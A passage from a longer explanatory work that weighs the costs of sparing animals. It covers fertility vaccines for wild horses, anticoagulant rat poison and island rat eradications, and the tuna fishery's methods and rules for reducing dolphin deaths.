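At $4,170 for a one-year dose, vaccinating saves the bureau nothing, because each treatment prevents about half a foal and so saves half the cost of a removal, or roughly $4,160. With a three-year dose at the same price, full vaccination costs a third as much as removal. Cheaper treatment would similarly reduce the cost of full vaccination, to $1.7 million if volunteers did most of the darting and each yearly treatment cost $500.

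Holding costs could change these results in either direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* reports that in 2020 the bureau estimated that each adoption saved $24,000. If lifetime care costs that much, a one-year dose is worth buying at any price up to about $6,000. Discounting future costs would lower that limit, because the bureau pays for a horse's care over many years.

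Removing horses without killing them costs $7,340 more per horse than killing them. Someone who chose to pay that would have a w of at least $7,340 per horse, about 14 times the $530 per beaver in the road example. Many of the ranchers who graze cattle on the same land would not pay it, but they don't have to, because Congress has ruled out killing and taxpayers cover the difference. The whole programme costs each American less than 50 cents a year, which fits the idea that wealth makes it easier to spare animals. But a rich country could just as easily have kept killing horses, and the bureau's costs rose only because voters objected.

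### Why the bureau still relies on removal

The bureau objects to darting mainly because the horses are hard to reach. Most wild horses avoid people, and the herds are spread over 25.5 million acres, at roughly one animal per 300 acres. A darter has to get within about 50 metres of a particular mare and find her again the following year. Even in herds that people can approach, volunteers spend many hours identifying and darting the animals. Colorado agreed to pay Wildlife Services about $100,000 to help with fertility control there in 2025, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Training for wild horse fertility control darting on BLM lands to begin*.

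In remote areas, the bureau has to catch mares by helicopter, vaccinate them and release them, then catch them again when the vaccine wears off. A short-lived dose can therefore cost almost as much as removal. A single dose that lasted several years would greatly reduce this cost.

Herd size is another obstacle. A vaccine prevents births, but wild horses can live for more than 20 years, so an overcrowded herd shrinks slowly. The bureau intends to treat more animals as herds approach their targets. Reaching those targets now would require removing about 60,000 animals, but holding facilities have room for only about 20,700 more. If the bureau waits until herds are near their targets, it may never use the vaccine on a large scale. At the proportions in the example, about 30,000 females would have to be on contraception at any one time to stop today's herds from growing. The 921 treatments in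 2025 were about 3% of that number.

These reasons explain why the bureau cannot rely on darts alone, but not why it treats so few of the horses it has already caught. For one round-up in Colorado in 2026, it planned to catch about 1,025 horses, remove 1,011 and treat 10 of the 14 it would release, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *2026 Piceance-East Douglas/West Douglas Wild Horse Gather* (2026). In fiscal 2023, it proposed to treat or sterilise a record 2,650 animals, according to Return to Freedom's *BLM advances wild horse fertility controls, reduces removals*, but gave only 720 fertility treatments.

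The bureau must feed the horses it has already removed and still holds, which leaves little money for anything else, and a vaccine saves money only years later. A road manager who can't afford a beaver device this year has the same problem. The Act also requires the bureau to remove surplus horses promptly, and ranchers want fewer horses now rather than in ten years.

Animal advocates also disagree about the vaccine. Keller (2026), in *BLM's investment in wild horse birth control betrays wild horses*, attacks both the bureau and the animal groups that support its plans for fertility control. Keller writes for Friends of Animals, which opposes the vaccine. An official who expands use of the vaccine can therefore expect criticism both from people who want the horses gone and people who want them left alone.

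The ban on killing does not make the bureau choose the cheapest remaining method. Its staff do not keep the money a vaccine saves, and Congress has kept paying to hold captured horses. Voters noticed when officials proposed killing horses, but few would notice if the bureau spent $15,000 feeding a horse whose birth it could have prevented for less.

Congress has started to set aside money for fertility control. The fiscal 2026 bill provided up to $11 million, according to American Wild Horse Conservation's *Congress Invests Up To $11 Million in Fertility Control*. In September 2026 the bureau announced another $30 million from the Department of Agriculture to train more people and reach remote herds. At $4,170 each, $30 million would pay for about 7,200 treatments. That is nearly eight times as many as in 2025, but about a quarter of the number needed each year if each dose lasts one year.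 The bureau also plans to continue round-ups throughout fiscal 2027.

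## Rat poison in cities and on islands

Landlords, farmers and conservationists all kill rats with brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. Landlords and farmers want to keep rats out of their buildings and grain, and they lose nothing if an owl dies from eating a poisoned mouse. Conservationists clear rats from islands to save seabirds, so killing birds works against their goal. Rats have far fewer defenders than wild horses, so they are a better test of how people treat animals they don't care about. In cities, sealed rubbish bins can probably control rats for less money than poison, but on islands, better equipment has let people exterminate rats over areas hundreds of times larger than they could clear in the 1980s.

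### How the poison works

The liver uses vitamin K to make several of the proteins that clot blood. An enzyme restores each molecule of the vitamin after use, so the liver can use it many times. Anticoagulant poisons block that enzyme. The clotting proteins already in the blood last a few days. When they run out, the rat bleeds internally, often into its gut, lungs or joints, and it usually dies within about a week of eating the bait.

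The delay helps whoever laid the bait, because rats avoid food that has made them ill but don't connect an illness with something they ate days earlier.

Warfarin, the first widely used anticoagulant rat poison, came onto the market around 1950. It usually kills a rat only after the rat has eaten it on several days. In 1958 rats on a Scottish farm survived it, and resistant rats soon turned up elsewhere. Many resistant rats carry an altered form of the enzyme that warfarin targets. Warfarin blocks this form poorly, so these rats went on breeding while others died. In the 1970s chemists produced stronger compounds, including difenacoum, bromadiolone and brodifacoum. These "second-generation" anticoagulants work against most resistant rats, and a single feed of brodifacoum can kill a rat.

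Brodifacoum also stays in the liver for months, so it can pass to any animal that eats the rat, which is called secondary poisoning. Salmon and Paul (2010), in *The Rat Island Rat Eradication Project*, explain that a poisoned rat keeps feeding normally for three or four days. By the time it is weak and easy to catch, it may contain several lethal doses.

Brodifacoum therefore takes less work than warfarin but is more dangerous to predators, like the cheaper and more harmful new method in the model.

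### Poison in British barn owls

Britain has one of the longest records of how far these poisons spread. The Predatory Bird Monitoring Scheme (PBMS) tests the livers of barn owls that members of the public find dead, and compares the results with those from 395 owls that died between 2006 and 2012. It usually tests 100 owls a year, but tested 88 in 2022 because of bird flu.

*Latest rodenticide surveillance finds stubborn barn owl residues* (King, 2022) reports second-generation anticoagulant rodenticides in 88% of the barn owls tested from 2020 and 87% of those from 2019. Barn owls eat mainly voles, shrews and mice, so the poison is reaching many small animals besides rats.

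Most of the barn owls in these surveys starved or hit vehicles, and many had only a little poison in their livers, so a residue doesn't mean that the poison killed the owl. It is harder to establish whether a small dose makes an owl slower or more likely to hit a car.

The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Second Generation Anticoagulant Rodenticides (SGARs) in Mammals and Predatory Birds* (2025) reports that rodenticide residues are rising in most of the species it covers. Brodifacoum accounts for most of the increase, while difenacoum has recently declined in barn owls. Residues became more common and larger after 2016, when Britain began to allow brodifacoum outside around buildings as well as indoors.

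The pesticide industry runs a training and stewardship scheme meant to reduce residues in wildlife, mainly because it faces the threat of tighter rules. Alan Buckle, who chaired the scheme, said regulators expected lasting reductions and might otherwise restrict who could use the poisons, according to NPTA's *Latest rodenticide surveillance finds stubborn barn owl residues*. He also suggested that resistance was spreading among rats and mice, so people were using more of the strong compounds. If so, the poisons are becoming less effective while doing more harm to owls.

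### What controls rats in a city

New York's exterminators use snap traps, glue traps, anticoagulants and carbon monoxide gas, according to Fortune (2024). The alternatives are to take away the rats' food, block their way into buildings or stop them from breeding.

| Method | Main cost | Effect on rats | Risk to other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant bait | Repeated visits | Numbers fall, then recover | High for predators |
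| Snap traps | Labour to set and check them | Useful in small areas | Low indoors |
| Sealed bins | About $50 for a household bin | Lasting, if most neighbours use them | Very low |
| Building repair | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars, mostly once | Keeps rats out, but not off the street | Very low |
| Fertility bait | A constant supply of bait | Unproven in large cities | Probably low |

Poison has to be repeated because it leaves the food supply alone. Suppose the rubbish on a city block can feed 100 rats, and an exterminator kills 90 of them. Assume the survivors multiply at a rate of 0.5 a month, slowing as food runs short. The standard equation for this kind of growth puts the number of rats after t months at

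100 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5t))

The ten survivors grow to 50 in a little over four months and to 90 in about nine months. If the exterminator returns each time the number reaches 50 and cuts it back to ten, he kills about 110 rats a year, and the block has an average of 27 rats.

If sealed bins removed 80% of the food, the block could support only 20 rats, and nobody would have to poison any. Forty bins at $50 each cost $2,000 once, while the exterminator costs about $1,400 a year at an assumed $500 a visit, so the bins would pay for themselves in about 18 months. The 80 rats that lost their food would have to move, starve or stop breeding. After that, far fewer rats would be born, and fewer would die each year.

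Bins are the cheaper method for the block, but a single landlord has little reason to buy them, even leaving aside any effect on owls. If 20 buildings share the block equally, one building's bins reduce the number of rats by only four, and the landlord pays their full cost. An exterminator who baits the landlord's own cellar gives quicker relief.

New York City required businesses to put their trash in lidded bins by March 2024, and in November 2024 it extended the rule to residential buildings with up to nine homes. Reported rat sightings have fallen year over year in every month since then, and in the first seven months of 2026 they were 22% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Progress' *New York City reports fewer rat sightings* (2026). The Sanitation Department attributes the decline to the bins.

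The timing supports the department's claim, but sightings are counted from phone calls and online reports, and people may have become less inclined to report rats. The city was also inspecting buildings and killing rats over the same period. Better evidence would come from comparing streets that got bins early with similar streets that got them late.

Residents wanted clean pavements and fewer rats, and that was reason enough to bring in the bins, regardless of any benefit to owls. A city indifferent to owls could have adopted the same rule years earlier and saved money, but it would have had to reorganise rubbish collection and overcome complaints about lost parking, because the large shared containers for bigger buildings stand in the street.

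### Birth control for rats

Flaco, an eagle-owl that escaped from the Central Park Zoo in 2023, influenced New York's rat fertility trial. He lived in the city for a year, to the delight of many New Yorkers, and died in February 2024 after apparently hitting a building. Tests found anticoagulant rat poison in his body and a severe viral infection that he had probably caught from eating pigeons.

In September 2024 the city council unanimously passed Flaco's Law, which ordered a trial of contraceptive bait in two neighbourhoods. The animal rights group PETA (2024) says it had pressed the city to replace poison and suffocation with bins and birth control. Shaun Abreu, who proposed the law, also called contraceptives more ethical and humane than other methods, according to Fortune.

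ContraPest, the bait that Abreu first proposed, interferes with female rats' ovaries and males' sperm. Unlike the horse vaccines, it works only if rats keep eating it. An earlier trial in the city failed. In Gothamist's *They tried to stop New York City rats from having babies*, Kathleen Corradi, then the city's director of rodent control, said it was very hard to get rats to eat anything but rubbish where it was available. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that rat numbers take three or four months to fall, and that he didn't know how the city had placed the bait or monitored the results.

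A small extension of the block example shows why both could have a point. Suppose that when food is plentiful, births add 60% to the population each month and deaths remove 10%. If the bait prevents a fraction f of births, the population eventually settles at this share of its former size:

(0.6 × (1 − f) − 0.1) / 0.5

Preventing half of all births cuts the population to 40%. Preventing one birth in ten cuts it only to 88%, a drop that is hard to detect because rat numbers also rise and fall with the seasons. To get rid of the rats completely, the bait would have to prevent more than 83% of births. Bins would make the bait more effective by leaving the rats hungrier and so more likely to eat it.

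The city planned to begin the new trial in Harlem in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Rat birth control rolls out in NYC this month*. Matt Deodato, an exterminator quoted in Gothamist's *NYC attempts to sterilize Manhattan rats with new, delicious birth control*, doubted that anyone would see a result, because rats avoid unfamiliar food. It is still unclear whether the bait has reduced the number of rats. The citywide fall in sightings doesn't show that it has, since the fall began months before the trial.

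Fertility bait is also likely to cost more than poison per rat affected, because a rat has to eat it repeatedly but needs to eat brodifacoum only once. A landlord who didn't care about rats or owls would have no reason to choose it.

### Bans in California and England

California has restricted anticoagulants more than any other American state. In 2014 it stopped sales of the second-generation compounds to the general public, but professionals kept using them, and the poisons kept turning up in wildlife. The state banned most uses from 2021. It extended the restrictions to diphacinone, an older and weaker anticoagulant, in 2024, and to warfarin and chlorophacinone in 2025.

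Concern for predators drove these laws. National Park Service researchers had found anticoagulants in nearly all the mountain lions they tested around Los Angeles, including P-22, who became famous after a photograph showed him beneath the Hollywood sign. The laws help rats only if people switch to rat-proof bins and building repairs rather than snap traps, which are legal and kill just as surely.

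The 2021 law made exceptions for farms, public health emergencies and the removal of invasive species from offshore islands. California can therefore allow brodifacoum on an island to protect seabirds, although it bans the poison behind a restaurant to protect hawks and mountain lions.

England's glue trap law is unusual because concern for the rodents was a large part of the case for it. A glue trap is a sticky board that holds an animal until someone kills it or it dies of exhaustion, thirst or its injuries. Campaigners argued that this was cruel to mice and rats, and that the boards also caught birds, hedgehogs and pets. The Glue Traps (Offences) Act passed in 2022 and took effect in July 2024. The public can no longer set the traps for rodents, and professionals need a licence, which they can get only to protect public health or safety when no other method is adequate.

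The act puts little burden on people, because a snap trap costs a few pounds and lasts for years. People can also still kill mice. The act shows that lawmakers gave some weight to how a mouse dies, but it is little evidence of how much they would give up to let it live.

### Larger and larger islands

Rats reached most of the world's island groups on ships. Many island birds evolved without mammals that hunt on the ground, so they nest in burrows or in the open, where rats eat their eggs and chicks. Killing most of the rats helps the birds only briefly, so conservationists try to kill every one.

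Eradicating rats from an island is much harder than ordinary pest control. Suppose an island has 100,000 rats. Poison that kills 99.99% of them leaves ten, which is enough to rebuild the population. If each rat independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is only about 37%. Each rat's chance of surviving has to fall to one in a million for the chance of eradication to reach 90%.

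Rats are most likely to survive where there is a gap in the bait. On small islands, workers could walk a grid and fill bait stations by hand. From the 1990s, helicopters carried the bait in a bucket with a spinning disc underneath that flung out the pellets. Pilots used satellite navigation to fly parallel, overlapping lines and to record where the bucket was open, so they could go back and fill any gaps.

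| Island | Baited | Area cleared of rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Breaksea, New Zealand | 1988 | 170 hectares |
| Kapiti, New Zealand | 1996 | 2,000 hectares |
| Campbell, New Zealand | 2001 | 11,300 hectares |
| Macquarie, Australia | 2011 | 12,780 hectares |
| South Georgia, South Atlantic | 2011–2015 | 106,800 hectares |

RNZ's *'Team Rat' Completes World's Largest Island Eradication* gives the areas of the New Zealand islands. The South Georgia government's (GSGSSI) page *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice* gives the area of Macquarie, and Mouse-Free Marion's *Leading the way to Marion* gives that of South Georgia. The largest island is more than 600 times the size of the smallest.

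People have tried to eradicate introduced vertebrates 1,550 times on 998 islands since 1872 (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022, *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*). The success rate was 88%, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded. Rats were the target in 820 of the attempts, and poison was the main method in 95% of the successful ones. The number of projects per year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area treated each year kept growing because later projects were on larger islands. Failures probably go unreported more often than successes, so the true success rate may be somewhat lower.

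South Georgia is a mountainous island 170 kilometres long, too large to clear of rats in one season. The project was possible because rats can't cross the glaciers that reach the sea, so a team could clear the land between two glaciers and leave it for two years without rats moving back in. Martin and Richardson (2017), in *Rodent eradication scaled up*, describe a trial on 128 square kilometres in 2011, followed by work on the other 940 in 2013 and 2015. A small charity ran the project and raised £10 million, or about £94 a hectare. In 2017 and 2018 searchers checked more than 4,600 detection devices and used three trained dogs, but found no sign of rodents. South Georgia declared itself free of them in May 2018.

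The team also killed the island's mice, which lived in only two areas. Martin and Richardson say the rats had higher priority, and that the planners added the mice because the equipment would already be there. The helicopters and bait for the rats lowered the extra cost of killing the mice, and the model predicts that agents will take on new projects when lower costs make them worthwhile.

### The eagles of Rat Island

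Poisoning rats can go wrong even when the people doing it want to save birds, as it did on Rat Island in Alaska's Aleutian chain. In the autumn of 2008, the US Fish and Wildlife Service and two conservation groups dropped about 46 tonnes of brodifacoum bait on the island's 2,800 hectares. By 2010 they could declare the island free of rats.

A team that returned in the spring of 2009 found dead birds along the beaches. Over that summer, searchers found the carcasses of 46 bald eagles, 320 glaucous-winged gulls and 54 other birds. Laboratory tests pointed to brodifacoum in 12 of the 16 eagles and 24 of the 34 gulls examined. The planners had concluded in their assessment that eagles exposed to the poison were "unlikely to die", according to Scientific American's *Did the Rat Island restoration effort kill 41 bald eagles?*.

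The three partners commissioned the review by Salmon and Paul, who found that the gulls had probably eaten the pellets. Two pellets were more likely than not to kill a gull. Eagles then ate gulls and rats. The planners knew of only 22 eagles on the island and expected most to leave in autumn to feed on salmon elsewhere. The carcasses apparently drew eagles from other islands, a possibility nobody had considered.

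The main cause was too much bait. The plan allowed 18 kilograms per hectare along the coast over two applications, but the crew spread about 33. The second application was supposed to be half the size of the first, but it was larger. The crew then spread all the spare bait, mostly on the coast where the gulls fed. Experienced advisers had twice warned that even the planned rate was higher than necessary.

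The crew could have taken the spare bait home. The project's plan put the cost of disposing of five tons at about $35,000, and the budget included $430,000 for idle boats and helicopters that the project never needed. If removing the bait had saved half of the eagles, it would have cost roughly $1,500 per eagle, and saving any gulls as well would have added nothing to the cost.

Because the planners didn't expect the eagles to die, they never compared the two sums, and it would be wrong to conclude that they valued an eagle at less than $1,500. They also feared that one surviving pair of rats would waste the whole project, and a severe storm was coming. Diphacinone would have been less dangerous to the birds, but rats have to eat it for several days, and nobody had used it to clear an island larger than 80 hectares. Most of the excess deaths came from poor records, unchecked calculations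 and a habit of using up all the available bait. A more careful agent with the same concern for birds would have killed fewer of them.

The planners also cared more about populations than individual birds. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Reports from Rat Reflect Successes and Concerns* (2009) calls any unnecessary loss of wildlife extremely important, but adds that the deaths would not significantly affect the eagle population, which was about 2,500 in the Aleutians and 50,000 in Alaska. That standard is reasonable for preventing extinction, but it would allow another 46 eagles to die on the next island.

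### Protecting birds from the bait

On South Georgia, an expert panel advised on the risk to birds before most of the baiting began. The team used less bait per hectare than most other projects, which saved money and killed fewer birds. They baited in three stages, so only part of each bird population was at risk in any season. Brown skuas, large scavenging seabirds, were especially likely to eat dead rats. On a small island where many of them nest, workers coated the eggs with oil so they wouldn't hatch, and the parents left on migration before the bait fell nearby.

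Many birds still died. The team fitted radio transmitters to South Georgia pintails, a duck found nowhere else, and later traced 21 of them, of which 13 were dead. The project went ahead because its managers expected the ducks to recover, and all seven affected species appear to have recovered within five years. The South Georgia pipit, which could hardly breed where there were rats, began nesting across the cleared land. Martin and Richardson argue that the bird deaths were preferable to losing many more birds to rats indefinitely.

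Workers on Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, took more care over individual birds. About 450 people live there, and rats had helped wipe out five kinds of bird found nowhere else. In 2019 workers dropped bait from helicopters over the forested mountains, scattered it by hand on farmland and set more than 23,000 bait stations in and around the settlement, according to the Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025).

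The baiting put two of the island's own birds in particular danger. The woodhen, a flightless bird with a population of little more than 200, eats bait, and the currawong eats rodents. Before the baiting, teams caught 233 woodhens and 129 currawongs and moved them into pens. They released ten woodhens early and found poison in their blood, so they held the others until a second group tested clean. Only eight of the 362 captive birds died. By December 2022 surveyors counted 1,108 woodhens, about five times as many as before the project.

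The pens and their keepers cost A$1.85 million, or about A$5,100 for each bird. The planners spent nothing comparable on buff-banded rails, which are common elsewhere, and searchers found 49 of them dead from the poison, brodifacoum. People had brought masked owls to the island in the 1920s to hunt rats. Without rats, the owls would have eaten more native birds, so the planners intended them to die from eating poisoned rodents. Workers later shot some of the surviving owls.

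### What greater capability meant for the rats

None of these precautions helped the rats. In most of the earlier cases, people wanted to keep roads dry or protect lambs, and killing animals was one way to do that. On the islands, people wanted to get rid of the rats, and the only established way to do that over a large area was to kill them all. Cheaper flying and better navigation made this possible on more islands without making it any less harmful to the rats.

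One counterargument is that extermination may kill fewer rats in the long run. Islanders on Lord Howe had poisoned and trapped rodents for decades. If an island has 100,000 rats and people kill 50,000 of them each year, continuing for more than two years kills more rats than a single extermination would. A 2003 study for Lord Howe found that extermination also saves money eventually. But extermination reduces deaths only where people would otherwise have kept killing rats. Nobody had been controlling rats across most of South Georgia, so the operation there only added to the number killed.

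The killing may also continue after the last rat is dead. The board on Lord Howe declared success too early in 2021, then found more rodents and had to remove those too. Surveys in 2023 showed that there were almost certainly none left. The island now has to guard its boats and aircraft against rodents permanently, and the board says that keeping them out is harder than removing them.

### Gene drives

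A gene drive could end a rodent population without poisoning any animals. Parents normally pass each gene variant to half of their offspring, but they pass a gene drive to far more. If the drive also makes females infertile, it can spread through the population until too few fertile females remain to sustain it.

Researchers at the University of Adelaide reported in 2022 that they had built such a system in laboratory mice. It combines a natural stretch of DNA that males can pass to about 95% of their offspring with an edit that disables a gene females need to reproduce. If females pass it on at the normal rate of 50%, the drive becomes about 1.45 times as common each generation while it is rare, because the two rates add up to 145% instead of the usual 100%. In the team's simulations, a few hundred modified mice could eliminate an island population of 200,000 in roughly 20 years.

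Gene drives for rodents remain at the laboratory stage. Conservationists wrote in 2019 that field trials with house mice were unlikely within ten years, and that rats would take longer. A helicopter dropping poison can clear an island of rodents in weeks, so a drive would be most useful on inhabited islands, where people object to the drops.

A gene drive would remove almost all of the danger to owls, eagles and ducks. The rodents would face infertility instead of a week of internal bleeding, though their population would still disappear. The greatest danger is that a modified mouse could travel by ship and carry the drive to places where mice are native. Some researchers are trying to prevent this by targeting gene variants that every mouse on one island carries and many mainland mice lack.

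## Dolphins and seabirds killed in fishing

Tuna boats in the eastern Pacific have killed about six million dolphins since 1959, and longline boats, which trail thousands of baited hooks, probably kill more than 100,000 seabirds a year worldwide. The crews don't want to kill these animals, since they have to cut dead dolphins out of the net, and a hooked albatross has taken bait meant for a fish. Dolphins and seabirds are therefore bystanders, like the owls that eat poisoned mice. Crews invented good ways to let dolphins escape, but deaths fell below 4,000 a year only after governments and buyers began to penalise boats that killed dolphins. Seabirds have had similar protection in Alaska but much less on the high seas.

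### Why tuna boats surround dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath schools of spotted and spinner dolphins. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) suggests that travelling together may protect the tuna, the dolphins or both from predators. The tuna stay shallow because the water below has very little oxygen. The dolphins come up to breathe and seabirds gather overhead, so fishing crews can find the tuna from far away. These large tuna also fetch a higher price than small ones.

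Until the late 1950s, crews caught tuna one at a time with hooks on poles, which killed few if any dolphins. Two inventions then made it practical to catch a whole school at once. Nylon netting was strong and didn't rot, and the power block, a hydraulic pulley, could haul in a net up to two kilometres long and 250 metres deep. Speedboats chase the dolphins towards the ship, and the tuna stay with them. The ship lays the net, called a purse seine, in a circle around both, and the crew draws the bottom shut with a cable. Each use of the net is called a set.

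Dolphins caught their flippers and beaks in the mesh and drowned, sometimes hundreds in one set. Wade (1995), in *Revised estimates of incidental kill of dolphins (Delphinidae)*, estimated that the boats killed 4.9 million dolphins from 1959 to 1972, or about 347,000 a year. The estimate relies on death counts from only 20 fishing trips, none before 1964, so the figures for the worst years are rough. For 1961, the peak year, the estimate is 559,000, with a standard error of 42%. Wade thinks even more may have died in the early years, because crews were only starting to learn how to release the dolphins.

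Catching tuna with purse seines was cheaper than with poles but killed far more dolphins. Tuna crews still adopted the seines within a few years.

### How crews let dolphins out of the net

In 1959 a captain from San Diego tried running his ship in reverse with about a third of the net still in the water, a manoeuvre fishers call backdown. The pull stretches the net into a long, narrow channel, and the dolphins gather at the far end, near the surface. As the ship keeps backing up, the floating edge at that end sinks a metre or more, and the dolphins slip out over it. The tuna tend to stay deeper, so the crew keeps most of them.

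Backdown spread quickly through the San Diego fleet after 1961, long before any law required it, because it saved time. In Wade's data, about 50 dolphins died per successful set with backdown, compared with 131 without it. The second figure comes from only 20 sets. Some of those crews may have skipped backdown because something had already gone wrong, so the difference may overstate how many dolphins the manoeuvre saved.

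Dolphins still got tangled on their way out. After a meeting of captains in 1970, Harold Medina replaced part of his net with a panel of finer mesh at the end where the dolphins escaped. The panel was about 220 metres long and 10 metres deep, and its holes were too small to trap most flippers and beaks, at two inches wide instead of four and a quarter. He and his cousin Joseph reported fewer dolphin deaths in the 1971 season. By the end of 1973, 60–70% of American tuna seiners had voluntarily fitted a Medina panel.

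Backdown is good evidence for the capability claim because it was faster as well as gentler, so even a crew that cared nothing for dolphins had a reason to use it. But an indifferent crew will release dolphins only while that is faster than untangling their bodies, and crews reached that limit early. In the late 1960s, they were already using backdown in about nine sets out of ten and still killed hundreds of thousands of dolphins a year.

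### What law, observers and buyers added

The table combines Wade's estimates up to 1972, estimates for American boats from Wahlen's *Incidental Dolphin Mortality in the Eastern Tropical Pacific Tuna Fishery*, and later counts from the *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) by the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC). Governments manage the fishery through the IATTC.

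| Year | Dolphins killed | Boats counted | What changed around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 559,000 | All | Backdown begins to spread |
| 1966 | 392,000 | All | – |
| 1970 | 433,000 | All | – |
| 1972 | 367,000 | All | Marine Mammal Protection Act; Medina panel spreading |
| 1973 | 125,000 | American | – |
| 1976 | 110,000 | American | First closure under a yearly limit, in November |
| 1977 | 23,000 | American | – |
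| 1978 | 14,000 | American | – |
| 1986 | 132,169 | All | Other countries' fleets have grown |
| 1989 | 98,451 | All | – |
| 1990 | 53,874 | All | American canners stop buying; dolphin-safe label |
| 1991 | 27,127 | All | – |
| 1992 | 15,539 | All | Countries agree on limits for each boat |
| 1993 | 3,601 | All | First year with an observer on every large boat |
| 2000 | 1,636 | All | – |
| 2024 | 859 | All | – |

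The yearly estimates, including those for years not shown here, add up to about 6.1 million dolphin deaths, excluding those caused by foreign boats from 1973 to 1978. *Dolphin Safe Fishing*, by Earth Island Institute, which has campaigned against the fishery since the 1980s, gives more than seven million.

American boats killed an average of 46 dolphins per set in the years up to 1972, 15 from 1973 to 1976 and three in 1977 and 1978, according to Wahlen. The first drop came as the Medina panel was spreading and Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which required the industry to bring deaths close to zero. The panel probably can't explain the whole drop. If 65% of boats had the panel in 1973 and it had prevented every death on those boats, the average would have fallen to 16, and it fell to 15. Since dolphins still died in nets with panels, crews must also have been taking more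 care in other ways. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because observers in 1973 sailed only with captains who had agreed to take them.

The second drop is better evidence that enforcement mattered. A court ruling in 1976 led the government to impose a yearly limit on dolphin deaths for the American fleet, and that November it banned the fleet from setting nets around dolphins for the rest of the year. In 1977 American boats set nets around dolphins slightly more often than in 1976 but killed almost 80% fewer of them. Gear was improving as well, but such a large fall in one year suggests that crews had already known how to save many more dolphins than they had been saving.

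In March 1981 another court barred the government from using observers' data to check whether captains followed the release procedures. The share of sets that killed at least one dolphin then rose significantly, although the average number of deaths per set did not change significantly. Wahlen warns that the timing doesn't prove that legal decisions caused these changes. But deaths fell when the law became stricter, and crews seem to have become less careful when it became harder to enforce.

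American law also pushed some of the killing onto other countries' boats. After the rules tightened in 1981, many American owners registered their boats abroad or fished elsewhere, while foreign fleets grew. By 1986 the number of dolphins killed each year was back above 130,000. The activist Samuel LaBudde took a job on a Panamanian boat in 1987 and secretly filmed dolphins dying in its net, and American television showed the footage.

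In April 1990 the three largest American canners announced that they would no longer buy tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. Later that year Congress reserved the dolphin-safe label for tuna from trips on which the boat had never used this method. Dolphin deaths fell by 72% between 1989 and 1991, before any country had agreed to limits for each boat. Consumers had never been able to tell from a can how the tuna was caught, and the label let those who cared about dolphins affect captains' earnings by choosing which tuna to buy.

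Foreign fleets wanted to sell in the United States again, and in 1992 the fishing countries agreed to put an observer on every large boat and give each boat its own limit on dolphin deaths. A captain who reaches the limit has to stop setting nets around dolphins for the rest of the year. Under a limit for the whole fleet, a careful captain could lose the season because of careless ones. The individual limits gave even captains who were indifferent to dolphins a strong reason to avoid killing them. Dolphin deaths fell by 77% in the first year.

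Boats still surround dolphins with nets, and they made 10,554 of these "dolphin sets" in 2024. No dolphin died in 96% of them, and the average was 0.08 deaths per set. Each boat was allowed about 41 dolphin deaths that year, and none reached its limit. IATTC credits the low number of deaths to better handling of the net. A net that collapses on itself traps dolphins in its folds. This kind of collapse happened in 29% of dolphin sets in 1986 and happens in fewer than 1% today.

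Ballance and colleagues attribute the largest reductions to changes in gear and fishing practice, most of which began with the fishers. Without backdown and the panel, a law could have reduced deaths that much only by ending dolphin sets. But crews had both by the early 1970s, and they still killed many dolphins in 1986, when few of them faced a penalty. Some later improvements also came from rules. Night sets made up 10% of dolphin sets in one large sample but caused 30% of the deaths, because the crew couldn't see the net well. Floodlights helped, and the rules now require boats to finish backdown within 30 minutes of sunset.

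Ballance and colleagues estimate that the observers cost about $1.6 million a year. If observers account for even a tenth of the fall in dolphin deaths since 1986, that comes to roughly $120 for each dolphin saved, not counting the fleet's spending on gear and training. By comparison, removing a wild horse without killing it costs $7,340. Even so, governments disagreed in August 2025 about how to divide the cost of observers, according to IATTC's *Note from the Chairperson*.

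### What the death counts leave out

Observers count the dolphins that die in the net, but the chase may kill others. From 1998 to 2000, boats chased the average spotted dolphin in the northeastern part of the fishery more than ten times a year and netted it about three times. That made two million captures a year, and observers recorded about one death per 6,300 captures. If one capture in a thousand led to an unseen death, the true toll would have been several times the official one.

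Calves are the most likely victims. A calf saves energy by swimming close beside its mother, and it may lose her when the school flees at high speed. In one analysis of spotted dolphins killed between 1973 and 1990, 75–95% of the nursing females had no calf with them in the net. If none of those calves survived, calf deaths were 14% higher than the observers' count. Other researchers found fewer pregnant females in schools near heavy fishing. These findings don't prove that the chase caused the losses. Since 2023, IATTC has been filming mothers and calves from drones to find out how often they separate.

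Nobody knows how well the dolphins have recovered. By 1993, the northeastern spotted dolphin had fallen to an estimated 19% of its pre-fishery population and the eastern spinner dolphin to 44%. The last full survey was in 2006, and no one has agreed to pay the $11–15 million a new one would cost. The fishery pays to count dead dolphins because its limits on dolphin deaths depend on that count, but boats lose nothing when a calf dies unseen.

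These hidden deaths are the best argument for the strict American label, which excludes tuna caught around dolphins even if every dolphin swims away. Fishing countries run a rival label for tuna from sets in which no dolphin died or was seriously injured. The US government tried to adopt that looser definition at the end of 2002, but environmental groups sued and a court blocked it. Mexico fought the American label at the World Trade Organization for about a decade. It won the right to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions, which lasted until the United States tightened its rules for tuna from other oceans. Mexico had a fair complaint, because the label doesn't reward captains for releasing every dolphin alive.

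### The move to floating objects

A boat that stops setting on dolphins can look for tuna under floating objects, where many kinds of fish gather. Crews used to search for drifting logs. In 1993 they began to put out their own rafts, called fish-aggregating devices, and large boats now use these for 97% of their floating-object sets, according to IATTC's *The Tuna Fishery in the Eastern Pacific Ocean in 2025* (2026). The net also catches the sharks, turtles and young tuna that gather under the rafts.

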